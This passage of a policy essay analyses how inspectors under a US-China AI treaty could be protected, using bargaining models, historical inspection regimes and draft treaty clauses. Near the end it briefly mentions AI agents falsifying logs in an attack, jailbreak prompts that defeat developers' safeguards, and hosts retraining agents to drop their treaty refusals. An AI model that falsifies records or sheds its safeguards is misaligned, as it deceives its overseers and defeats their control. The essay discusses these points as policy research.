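The last two rows reverse the original result. The laggard would break its promise if questioning the leader's engineer were worth 40 to it, even though it valued the exchange highly. A leader with only 5 to gain would keep its promise. All these numbers are invented, and a lead doesn't by itself show whose inspectors are in more danger. The stakes can also change quickly, since the laggard's gain from detaining an engineer might jump the week after the leader announced a breakthrough.

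### How large the gap is

Researchers estimate how far Chinese AI models are behind American ones, though nobody can measure these stakes directly. Epoch AI, an American research institute, combines the results of many tests into a single index of ability. In January 2026 it reported that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag varying between four and fourteen months. Scher and colleagues' rough estimate is similar, at six months.

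Epoch's figure predates most of the models released in 2026, and it has other limits. Outsiders can usually test only the models companies make available, so either country may have a better one that nobody else has seen. Companies also train their models to do well on familiar tests, which can make a model look closer to the best than it is in ordinary use. The lag also doesn't measure how many copies of a model each country can run, which depends on its chip supply.

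A lag in months is also hard to translate into a difference in ability. If AI progress doubled in speed, the same seven-month lag would represent twice as much progress. Negotiators should perhaps pay more attention to the range than to the average, because a lead that has varied between four and fourteen months within three years could change a good deal during an agreement.

### When the lead is changing

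A changing lead can be more dangerous than a large one. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that because fighting destroys things both sides want, both would usually prefer some division of the benefits to a war. But if one side expects to be stronger later, it can't guarantee that it won't use that strength to demand more. The side that is stronger now foresees this and may act while it still can. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*.

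In Powell's model, two sides divide a benefit worth 1 in each period. Either side can use force to secure a share for good, but doing so destroys part of the benefit. Let *B* be the value of the whole stream of benefits. The rising side could secure *M*<sub>1</sub> by force now and a larger amount, *M*<sub>1</sub>′, in the next period. The other side could secure *M*<sub>2</sub> now. Bargaining breaks down if:

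*d* × *M*<sub>1</sub>′ − *M*<sub>1</sub> > *B* − (*M*<sub>1</sub> + *M*<sub>2</sub>)

An agreement fails when the shift in power from one period to the next (the left side of the inequality) is larger than what the two parties together save by not fighting (the right side).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI leader has a 70% chance of winning a confrontation now, a confrontation destroys a fifth of the benefits, and *d* is 0.95. If the leader acts now, it gets an average of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 per period, worth 11.2 in total.

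If the leader waits, the laggard will catch up by the next period, cutting the leader's chance of winning to 40%. The laggard could then secure 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48, per period by force, and would accept no less in a negotiation. That leaves the leader at most 0.52 per period. Even if the laggard let the leader have everything in the first period, waiting would be worth only 1 + 19 × 0.52, or about 10.9, so the leader does better by acting now. If the leader's chance of winning fell only to 60%, waiting could be worth up to 13.9 and the two could reach a deal.

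Powell writes about war, not inspectors, but he notes that the same logic applies to other wasteful uses of power, such as coups. The leading side in AI could expel the inspectors, abandon the agreed limits and rush to secure its advantage before the trailing side caught up. It might be tempted to do this if the agreement slowed it down while foreign engineers studied its methods, because that could shift power to the trailing side. The trailing side could promise never to use what its inspectors had learned, but little would hold it to that promise once it had caught up.

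If the lead is growing, the laggard's position worsens with every month it waits, so it has more reason to seize the leader's engineers or sabotage the leader's data centers while doing so could still make a difference. A large but stable lead doesn't create this pressure, although it can still make the leader indifferent to retaliation.

More information wouldn't solve the problem, because in Powell's model both sides already know how strong the other is and will be. His example is Britain in 1939, which became less willing to make concessions as it learned more about what Hitler wanted. Inspectors' reports could have a similar effect if they showed the leading side that its rival was about to overtake it.

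Opening laboratories gradually might help. Powell discusses an earlier model by Fearon in which states bargain over land that gives them military strength. They can avoid war through a series of small concessions as long as each one shifts power only slightly. A concession that shifts power suddenly, such as giving up a mountain pass, risks war. In Powell's version, if war destroys a fifth of the benefits, war becomes certain only if the chance of winning jumps by at least 25 percentage points.

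Scher and colleagues propose introducing their agreement in stages, which fits this result. But knowledge is harder to hand over in small pieces than land. If a leader's advantage rested on one training method, an inspector who understood it could take the whole advantage home in an afternoon.

### Inspectors in defeated Germany

The Allied inspections of Germany after the First World War were extremely unequal because Germany had no right to inspect anyone in return. Tanner (1992), in *From Versailles to Baghdad*, groups them with those the UN imposed on Iraq as arms control of defeated states.

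The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned military aircraft, tanks and submarines. Three Inter-Allied Commissions of Control checked German compliance with the land, naval and air terms. The articles setting out their powers, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control*, let them go anywhere in Germany as often as they wished. Germany had to supply documents and labour and pay for the commissions, which cost it about 28.8 million gold marks. The articles promised the inspectors "all necessary facilities" but not immunity from arrest.

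Some German officials obstructed the inspectors from the start. In *Disarmament in Perspective*, a study for the US arms control agency, Burns and Urquidi (1968) describe how the liaison officers who were supposed to help the inspectors often hindered them. An officer might fail to turn up, which gave the head of a barracks or factory an excuse to refuse entry. Others delayed visits by claiming that someone would attack the inspectors. According to TribLive's *What arms inspections wrought*, liaison officers also warned sites of coming inspections, and Germans denounced factory visits as commercial espionage. An AI company would probably make the same accusation.

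The warnings about attacks were sometimes genuine. In March 1920 German soldiers at a barracks in Brandenburg stoned visiting Allied officers and injured two of them. The Oamaru Mail's *German Attacks on Allied Officers* (1920) reported a suspicion that someone in authority had arranged the attack, because the soldiers obeyed at once when their commander ordered them to fall in. In Bremen, police struggled to rescue Allied naval officers from a crowd that wanted to throw them into the dock. The German government promised to suppress such attacks.

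It didn't succeed completely. Crowds stoned Allied vehicles at Ingolstadt and Passau in late 1922, and Germany paid a fine for the attacks. In January 1924 a crowd in Stuttgart got past a large police guard and hit British and Italian officers on the head as they sat in their car, according to the Auckland Star's *Occupied Germany* (1924). But these attacks were exceptions. A British general on the commission wrote that the work had gone smoothly apart from the incidents of 1922.

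The commissions had no power to punish obstruction. They had to ask the Allied governments to act, and those governments disagreed about why Germany was not meeting the terms. At a conference in April 1920, the British and Italian leaders argued that Germany was mostly unable to meet them in time, while the French prime minister thought it was acting in bad faith.

In May 1921 the Allies threatened to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, over disarmament and unpaid reparations. Germany gave in, and by the autumn it had carried out most of the military terms. In January 1923 France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr, mainly over reparations rather than disarmament. Germany then refused to cooperate with inspections that included French or Belgian officers. The British made a few visits without them but soon declined to continue. The threat of occupation had helped the inspectors,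 but the occupation itself led to a halt in inspections that lasted almost two years.

The Allies negotiated a new general inspection, which began in September 1924. Inspectors made almost 800 visits in six weeks, with few serious incidents. They found that Germany had revived its banned General Staff under another name, was training short-term recruits and still had surplus weapons. The Allies responded by postponing their withdrawal from the northern Rhineland, which gave Germany a reason to cooperate. In October 1925 the arms manufacturer Krupp finally began demolishing its large gun factories.

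The last commission left on 31 January 1927. Burns and Urquidi say a dispute over fortifications in eastern Germany was still unresolved, but according to the State Department's notes, an agreement signed the same day settled it. The League of Nations took over responsibility for supervision but never carried out an inspection. Hitler openly rejected the limits in 1935.

Whether the inspections failed is debatable. Burns and Urquidi report that, judging by captured German documents, the inspectors missed no significant violation, but they warn that treaty violators may not leave records for historians. In *German Disarmament After World War I*, Shuster (2006) argues that the inspections worked. The governments that stopped inspecting are at least as responsible as the inspectors for what happened after 1927.

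The case is less encouraging about protecting inspectors. The Allies could make Germany pay for attacks on inspectors because they had won the war and had troops in the Rhineland. Neither the United States nor China could occupy part of the other to make it admit inspectors.

The arrangement also created resentment. Time's *Momentous Transition* described about 200 Allied officers "living well at Germany's expense", each with a car and a German driver. More seriously, the Allies had promised that German disarmament would lead to a general reduction in weapons. Burns and Urquidi write that the Allies' failure to keep that promise gave Germany a strong moral argument against the limits imposed on it, which won sympathy in Britain and the United States.

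A Chinese government that was behind in AI might have similar objections. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, says that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a party that has better technology. According to *MAD problem*, China's nineteenth-century "unequal treaties" have made Chinese officials wary of deals that could keep the country in second place. Some in China also suspect that requests for safety data are a trick to obtain Chinese technology. A country that is behind and feels humiliated might break a promise even when it would do better to keep it.

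### Powerful states that choose what to show

The Allies admitted no German inspectors, so the German case doesn't show how the stronger side behaves when it hosts inspectors. The five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, provide some evidence. The treaty requires every member except these five to accept IAEA *safeguards*, the agency's system of declarations and inspections, on all its peaceful nuclear activities.

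During the negotiations, West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries objected that inspections would burden their nuclear companies and expose their secrets, while American competitors would not be inspected. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to let the IAEA inspect American nuclear plants too, except those with direct national security significance. Britain made a similar offer. All five nuclear-weapon states, including China in 1988, eventually signed *voluntary offer agreements* with the agency.

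These agreements leave the host government largely in control. It decides which plants to offer and can later withdraw one. The IAEA chooses which of the offered plants to inspect, and normally picks only a few, because its budget is limited and it has more reason to look for secret bomb-making in countries that have promised not to make bombs.

An inspector on such a visit has little to fear. Her host gains almost nothing by interfering with her as she measures uranium at a plant it chose to open. The treaty also lets the host keep nuclear weapons, so she is unlikely to find anything that would get it into serious trouble. In the formula, *G* is so small that even a leader with a low *L* keeps its promise.

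An AI leader could likewise offer inspectors access to some ordinary data centers while keeping its best laboratory closed. The inspectors would be quite safe but would learn little of importance. Voluntary safeguards are therefore weak evidence that a leader would protect inspectors who might discover something it wanted to hide.

Johnson's reason for making the offer is more encouraging. The United States wanted dozens of other countries to accept inspections, and refusing them itself could have put that at risk. It therefore had a reason to accept inspectors even if it learned little from other countries' plants. An AI leader that wanted many countries to limit their data centers might accept inspectors for the same reason.

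### Would a leader want inspectors at all?

Daley, in War on the Rocks, argues that a leader expecting a lasting advantage would have no incentive to join in monitoring. Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. Both might want such warnings if neither was confident that a lead would last. But if a lead could become permanent, a warning would mainly help the country that was behind. Daley adds that some nuclear agreements rested partly on parity and mutual vulnerability, and that an AI race with a permanent winner may offer no comparable basis for restraint.

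This argument depends on what the leader believes, and the leader could be wrong, since leads in AI have so far lasted only months. But a government that wrongly expected a permanent victory would be just as dangerous to the inspectors in its laboratories, at least until it discovered its mistake.

AI Frontiers is more hopeful because it argues that the main dangers are the same for both countries. Mass unemployment, terrorists with new weapons and out-of-control AI agents would cause turmoil everywhere, whichever country had developed the systems. Each government therefore needs to know that the other is not being reckless. The commentary also expects the country that is behind to catch up fairly quickly through stolen secrets. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* similarly compares the situation to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union worked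 to prevent accidental nuclear escalation and the spread of nuclear weapons despite being adversaries.

Shared danger would increase the leader's *L*, because if the exchange ended, the leader would no longer know what was happening in the other side's laboratories. Rapid leaks would make a permanent lead less likely and so increase *d*. Both changes would make inspectors safer. However, the most powerful systems, and probably the most dangerous, would be the leader's own. The leader may think it can control them without foreign help and see little urgent danger in a rival that is months behind. Leaks can also endanger inspectors. A leader that is losing its advantage to theft has more reason to act before its rival catches up, as in Powell's model, and to treat every foreign engineer as a suspect.

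Scher and colleagues think that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would plausibly lead to human extinction, whoever built it, so no one would gain by being first. A government that agreed could give up its lead and would have a strong reason to keep the inspections going. The leader's willingness to accept inspections therefore depends largely on whether it expects the race to end in victory or in disaster. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

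An international inspectorate might protect inspectors even without this change of mind. Its staff would work for neither rival, so what they learned need not reach companies on the trailing side. A host that mistreated them would also break a promise to every member state, so more states could respond than if it had made the promise only to its rival.

Suppose the leader loses 0.3 per period from its rival's response and 0.02 from the response of each of 30 other members. Its total loss per period, *L*, is then 0.9. With *d* at 0.95, its future loss is 17.1, which is more than the 10 it would gain by breaking its promise. If only ten of the 30 respond, *L* falls to 0.5 and the future loss to 9.5, so the leader breaks its promise.

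Even ten may be optimistic. A country whose companies and hospitals run on the leader's AI systems would have a strong reason to do no more than protest. The IAEA's Board took no action when Iran excluded experienced inspectors in 2023, and Iran had far less power to punish its critics than the United States or China would.

The design of the inspectorate could also reduce what the leader has to reveal. Daley describes a secretariat, governed jointly by the two countries, that would receive only narrowly defined records of chip use and request access to a site when the evidence suggested a violation. The MIRI draft would reassure the leader less, because its technical body must pass what it learns to both the United States and China. The laggard would then receive the leader's secrets from an international official instead of from its own inspector.

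An outside body can compensate for a capability gap only if it keeps the leader's methods secret from the side that is behind. That side would then have to accept the body's conclusions without seeing all the evidence, which would be hard for a government that already suspects the leader of using safety concerns to hold it back.

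## Treaty provisions that could protect AI inspectors

An AI agreement could include protections for inspectors that work even when the host has little to fear from the other side's retaliation. Existing drafts contain very few, so negotiators would have to borrow most from other treaties.

### What the AI drafts promise

None of the fifteen articles in the draft by Scher and colleagues gives inspectors immunity from arrest or protects their papers. They mostly give inspectors duties, such as leaving all data at the training site and taking "absolute care" to protect the host's secrets. The draft leaves many details to annexes, but the ones it mentions deal with technical matters like the definition of an AI chip.

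Another version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, has the same gap. Its writers admit that they are not well versed in international law, which may explain the gap. It would create an international agency with a 15-member council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, and the treaty's members would elect the other ten.

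*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets the same limit of 10<sup>24</sup> calculations but covers inspection in much less detail. The draft treaty states that a protocol is needed to let independent evaluators investigate inside a country, but it only obliges governments to negotiate one in good faith. The treaty could take effect 60 days after a second country ratified it, so the limit might apply for years before anyone had a right to check compliance.

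| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It | Miotti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | Mainly the US and China, coordinated by a technical body | The new agency | Independent evaluators, under a later protocol |
| Who approves a challenge inspection | The US and China together | A majority of the council | No rule |
| Immunity for inspectors | None | None | None |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Asylum, travel documents and a ban on retaliation | The same | "Appropriate protections" |
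| Who decides that a state broke the rules | The US and China together | A majority of the council | No rule; states negotiate or choose another peaceful method |
| Notice before withdrawal | 12 months | 12 months | 6 months |

An inspector might be able to use the whistleblower clause in the first two drafts. It protects anyone who in good faith gives credible information about a violation, including public officials and "other persons with material information". It forbids imprisonment, visa cancellation and restrictions on movement, and it also covers family members. But this protection would begin only when the inspector had a violation to report, which would give her a reason to allege one whenever she felt unsafe.

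The voting rules matter as much as the missing immunity. If American police arrested a Chinese inspector, the draft by Scher and colleagues would let the United States block a finding that it had violated the agreement, because both members of the Executive Council must consent. Under the If Anyone Builds It version, eight of the 15 council members could make that finding over American objections. They could then call for sanctions or require the United States to give up AI hardware, but they could not force it to comply.

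The majority version would also make inspectors less threatening to a country that is ahead in AI. Its agency would share information about declared training runs only if it found a violation, while the technical body in the other draft must pass everything to both the United States and China. Any protections would also be harder to remove, because a single member state could block an amendment. Under the other draft, the United States and China could make amendments by themselves.

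These gaps are common in the wider literature. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, does not cover how to respond once someone detects a violation. It also leaves out legal and commercial barriers and sovereignty disputes, though it acknowledges that these may become obstacles sooner than the technology does.

### What Washington and Beijing might accept

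Neither government has said what protection it would give the other's inspectors. The closest to a joint view comes from Shih and colleagues, a group that includes both Chinese and Western researchers. They want to turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims that can be checked, and they discuss how the two countries could develop verification technology that both trust. They say that finding arrangements both sides could accept will require more research and talks with public authorities and industry.

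Some Chinese experts would prefer methods that need fewer foreign inspectors on site. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, favours repeatable tests by third parties and tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. Cryptography can already prove some facts about a model to an outsider without revealing its parameters or data. Such methods would protect inspectors indirectly, because a host has less reason to search the laptop of someone who has seen only a proof. But these proofs cover only declared computers, so someone would still have to look for undeclared ones.

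The United States and China may well start with something much smaller than inspections. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, recommends "AI safety in parallel", which he describes as modest and pragmatic. The name suggests that each country would do most of the work at home. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that even talks about AI safety are vulnerable to disputes over access, verification and security.

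The protections could be written as a separate annex that covers either a single visit or a permanent inspectorate. In 1991, the UN settled the status of its weapons inspectors in Iraq through an exchange of letters. The United States and China could do the same for a dozen engineers on a trial visit, long before they agreed on any limit to training runs.

### Harm to an inspector as a breach

The annex should state that detaining, threatening or injuring an inspector violates the agreement itself. Otherwise a host could describe an arrest as an ordinary police matter unrelated to AI. Scher and colleagues already treat the mistreatment of whistleblowers as a violation that goes to the Executive Council. A one-line change, adding "and inspectors", would extend that provision to inspectors.

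That line would need a limit, because under the same draft the Council can respond to any violation by recommending Protective Actions, which include military strikes. A later article reserves those actions for stopping the development of superintelligence, but a government looking for a pretext could argue that a host would only arrest an inspector if it had something to hide. The annex should specify that harm to an inspector never justifies force by itself.

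Iraq shows why this matters. In November 2002 the UN Security Council warned in a resolution that false declarations and failure to cooperate with inspectors would be a further "material breach" of Iraq's obligations. Four months later the United States and Britain invaded, partly citing that wording as justification. Many other governments denied that the resolution had authorised a war.

### Penalties without a vote

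A finding of breach has little effect if the guilty state can veto the penalty. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran avoided this problem. If a participant complained that Iran was seriously violating the agreement, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later.

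The same reversal would work on a two-member council. If China held an American inspector, the penalty would begin unless both countries voted to stop it. But either government could start the process by inventing an arrest, so the trigger should be a fact that a third party can check in person.

A daily call to headquarters would be a simple start. If an inspectorate had 100 people in the field and each missed a call by accident once in 1,000 days, there would be a false alarm about every ten days. A missed call should therefore do no more than start a timetable such as this one:

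1. Within 24 hours of the missed call, a diplomat from a neutral country must see the inspector in person and alone.
2. If the host prevents the meeting, or the diplomat finds that the host is holding her, deliveries of AI chips to the host stop at hour 48.
3. After seven days, the host starts to lose a deposit that it paid when it joined the agreement.
4. Deliveries resume once the diplomat certifies that she is free to work or has left the country safely. The host doesn't get back the part of the deposit it has lost.

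Inspections and remote monitoring would continue throughout. If the rest of the inspectors left whenever one was arrested, a host that wanted to get rid of them would have a reason to make an arrest.

The Iranian case also shows how an automatic penalty can fail. Russia and China refused to recognise the return of the sanctions, so the effect depended on which governments applied them. The sanctions also didn't get inspectors back into Iran's main nuclear sites. A penalty works best as a threat, and it may provide little leverage once the host has decided to accept it.

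### A neutral guarantor and a quick release

When two states break off relations, diplomatic law already lets each ask a neutral third state to look after its interests, provided the host country accepts the choice. Switzerland took on this role for the United States in Iran in 1980. An AI agreement should name the neutral guarantor at the start, because a host that was already detaining an inspector could reject every candidate.

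The guarantor would keep the list of protected inspectors, visit any the host detained and certify their release. It would need to be a country that both sides trusted and neither could easily punish. Few countries may qualify, since one that depended on American or Chinese AI systems would be reluctant to certify that its supplier had broken the rules. To reduce this problem, each side could name one guarantor, and either guarantor could issue the certificate. But a guarantor might then certify a false claim to help the side that named it. Requiring both guarantors to sign would prevent this, though it would also let the one named by the host delay the penalty.

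Courts are a weaker option for China and the United States. China never joined the protocol that lets the International Court of Justice hear disputes about diplomats, and the United States announced its withdrawal in 2018. Miotti leaves disputes to negotiation or any other peaceful means the parties choose, so a host country could keep negotiating while it held an inspector in jail.

The law of the sea offers a faster model. When a country seizes a foreign ship for certain offences, such as illegal fishing, it must promptly release the ship and crew once the owner posts a reasonable bond. If the two governments can't agree within ten days on which court should hear a dispute about the release, the ship's home country can take it to an international tribunal. The tribunal decides only whether the ship should be released, and leaves the original charge to the local courts.

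An AI agreement could keep three arbitrators on call to decide within 48 hours whether a detained person is on the list of protected inspectors. If she is, the host would have to let her leave, and the governments could argue about spying after she is home. She would not have to wait in custody while they settle which of her acts were official. A bond from her government could cover any damage she had done.

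The arbitrators would have no police to enforce their orders. In May 2019 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered Russia to release 24 Ukrainian sailors it had captured six months earlier. Russia did not let them go until September, as part of a negotiated prisoner exchange, though the order may have helped.

### Making the host lose something it values

In the earlier example, the leader in AI breaks its promise to inspectors because it gains 10 and loses only 0.3 per period, or 5.7 in total. Suppose the agreement also gives the leader another benefit worth 0.4 per period, which it would lose if it mistreated an inspector. The loss rises to 0.7 per period, or 13.3 in total, which is more than the gain of 10, so the leader keeps its promise.

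The extra benefit must be larger when the future is uncertain. With a 10% chance in each period that the relationship stops mattering, the same 0.7 adds up to only about 4.1, and the extra benefit would have to be about 1.4 per period, more than three times as much. If the relationship is stable but the other side detects only half of all breaches, the extra benefit must be just over 0.75.

Chip access is the most obvious benefit to link to the treatment of inspectors. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, only members may run large groups of AI chips. Chip sales between members are normally approved, and sales to outsiders are normally refused. The draft presents this as a reason to join. It could also be a reason to treat inspectors well, if a member that detained one lost its chip supply.

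A threat to withhold chips would work better against a country that is behind. American companies design most AI chips, so the threat would worry China more than the United States. But the United States also depends on foreign suppliers. Scher and colleagues note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine essential to their production. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory threaten an American government that jailed a Chinese inspector, but they would be very unlikely to do so because both rely on the United States for their defence.

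For states worried about withdrawal, Scher and colleagues mention a more drastic option: new chips could contain locks that need regular approval from several countries to keep running. If withholding approval were also the penalty for harming an inspector, the weaker side could help stop the leader's chips from running. The leader might value keeping them running at far more than 1.4 per period.

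But such a powerful lock would also be dangerous. Refusing approval by mistake or out of malice could shut down hospitals as well as laboratories, and a hacker who took over the approval system could do the same without any government's consent. The technology isn't ready either. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop controls that could resist a capable state trying to break them in secret. A safer lock would slow the chips in stages and exempt emergency services.

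Stopping deliveries also requires someone to check that the host isn't getting chips elsewhere. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) divide this task into checking where the chips are, who uses them and what for. They examine methods that governments could introduce within about a year. In the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy edition, they call on-site inspections effective but expensive, and warn that someone could use AI to fake a remote video tour. Enforcing a halt in deliveries after a host mistreats inspectors might therefore require more on-site inspections.

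#### A deposit

A deposit has an advantage over future benefits because the host can lose it immediately. Let *D* be the amount the host forfeits for a breach, with the other symbols as before. The host keeps its promise if:

*G* ≤ *D* + *L* × *d*/(1 − *d*)

The leader who loses only 5.7 in future benefits would need a deposit of 4.3. With the 10% risk, the leader's future loss is about 1.8, so the deposit would have to be about 8.2. That is a large sum, but the deposit doesn't lose value when the host stops caring about the future.

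The release of the American hostages in Tehran in January 1981 used a similar arrangement. The United States had frozen Iranian money, and almost $8 billion of it went into an account at the Bank of England under the name of Algeria's central bank. The money could be paid out only after Algeria certified that the hostages had left Iran safely, so neither side had to trust the other to act first.

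An AI agreement would set up the account before anyone was in danger. Part of a forfeited deposit should compensate the inspector, and the rest should go to the inspectorate, because paying it to her government would give that government a reason to provoke an arrest. A state that expects AI to make it dominant may care little about losing money, so the deposit could instead consist of computing power. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could place important AI data centers in third countries, which could confiscate them if the owner left the agreement. The host countries could also confiscate the data centers if the owner harmed an inspector, although they might hesitate to seize a superpower's property.

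### Protection that outlasts the agreement

Inspectors may be in most danger when a country is withdrawing from a treaty. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a withdrawing state must give 12 months' notice and, during that time and under international supervision, remove its large groups of AI chips or make them permanently unusable. Inspectors would be overseeing the loss of some of the country's most valuable machines while relations were at their worst. The draft doesn't specify what would protect any inspectors still there when the 12 months ended.

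General treaty law helps inspectors somewhat, because ending a treaty doesn't cancel rights the parties already acquired under it. A host could still dispute whether an inspector's immunity was one of those rights. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 have a clearer rule. A state can leave them with a year's notice, but if it is at war when it gives notice, it remains bound until there is peace and protected people have been released and returned.

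An AI annex could adopt this rule for all withdrawals. Protection would last until the last inspector and her papers had left, and immunity for official acts would continue afterwards. The annex would also have to cover cases where a state claimed the agreement was already void or ignored the notice period.

North Korea did something close to that. It expelled IAEA inspectors at the end of December 2002 and announced on 10 January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea said one day was enough because it had suspended an earlier withdrawal in 1993 one day before it was due to take effect. The inspectors got out safely but lost their access, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the sanctions that followed did not stop the country's nuclear programme.

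Disputed territory needs a similar rule, so that protection doesn't depend on who owns the land. Taiwan isn't a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the agency. Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI. China would have to tolerate it, and the annex could make that easier by stating that an inspector's visit doesn't affect any claim to sovereignty.

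### AI agents that refuse to break the treaty

Legal researchers have proposed "treaty-following" AI agents, which would carry out a government's instructions except those that conflict with a particular treaty. The proposal concerns treaties in general, so using it to protect inspectors is an extrapolation, and none of the three drafts includes the idea.

A host might use AI agents to track inspectors through a city's cameras, break into their laptops, invent evidence for a criminal charge or fake the records they came to read. If its agents refused, the host would need people to do this work, which would be slower, and any of them could become a whistleblower. In the example, suppose the leader would lose 13.3 if the other side detected its breach. With a 50% chance of detection, the expected loss is about 6.7, and the leader breaks its promise. If the need for human accomplices raised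 the chance of detection to 80%, the expected loss would be 10.6, just enough to make the leader keep its promise.

The idea has serious problems. The host controls its agents and could retrain one to remove the refusal, or use a different model. Scher and colleagues point out that people can still fairly easily write prompts that make leading models do things their developers tried to prevent. An agent might also fail to recognize an inspector's laptop. Giving it a list of protected people would help, but hackers could use the same list to find targets.

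Agents falsified logs during the Hugging Face attack, which is a reason to doubt that current AI systems would reliably obey a treaty. Their refusals might still be useful as a second safeguard. A government could adopt the rule first for its police and border agencies, where a mistaken arrest is most likely and the government has less reason to cheat.

### Outline of a protection annex

In the table, "precedented" means that an existing treaty or arrangement contains a similar rule. As Scher and colleagues say about their own draft, a precedent shows that governments can agree to something, not that it will work.

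| Clause | Precedented or new | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The host approves inspectors and issues visas before anyone calls an inspection | Precedented: chemical weapons inspections | The host rejects the most skilled candidates |
| 2. Inspectors have a diplomat's immunity during the visit, and keep it for official acts afterwards | Precedented: chemical and missile inspections | Local courts ignore it because no domestic law supports it |
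| 3. The host may expel an inspector without proof, but may not hold her | Precedented: diplomats | The host expels anyone who gets close to a violation |
| 4. The host may not search inspectors' papers and data | Precedented for papers and, in Luxembourg, for data; new for AI search tools | The host copies the data secretly |
| 5. Inspectors may leave at any time by routes agreed in advance | Partly precedented: diplomats in wartime | Fighting closes every route |
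| 6. Harming an inspector breaches the agreement but never justifies force | New in this combination | A state treats the breach as a pretext for an attack |
| 7. No state may suspend these protections as a countermeasure | Precedented for diplomats; new for inspectors by name | An angry government ignores the ban |
| 8. A neutral guarantor visits any detained inspector within 24 hours | Precedented for the guarantor; new for the deadline | The host refuses entry, or the guarantor is afraid to report |
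| 9. Arbitrators order release within 48 hours | Precedented for ships and crews; new for inspectors | The host disobeys |
| 10. Chip deliveries stop unless both sides vote to continue them | Precedented for sanctions on Iran; new for chips | The host has enough chips, or another supplier |
| 11. The host forfeits a deposit | Precedented in the 1981 hostage deal; new as a standing arrangement | The host expects to gain more than it would lose |
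| 12. No Protective Action may hit a building where inspectors are present | New | The attacker thinks it has only hours to act |
| 13. Protection applies in disputed territory and at rented data centers | Partly precedented: IAEA inspections in Taiwan | A government that claims the territory objects |
| 14. Protection continues after withdrawal until everyone has left | Precedented in the Geneva Conventions; new for inspectors | The host denies that the agreement was ever valid |
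| 15. Government AI agents refuse to help harm inspectors | New | The host retrains them |

The two governments could adopt the first five clauses for a trial visit without agreeing on anything else about AI. Clauses 10 and 11 would be the hardest to negotiate, because the country that is ahead would be giving its rival leverage. It might accept them if it badly wanted to send its own inspectors to the other country, or if the deposits were equal and a country it trusted held them.
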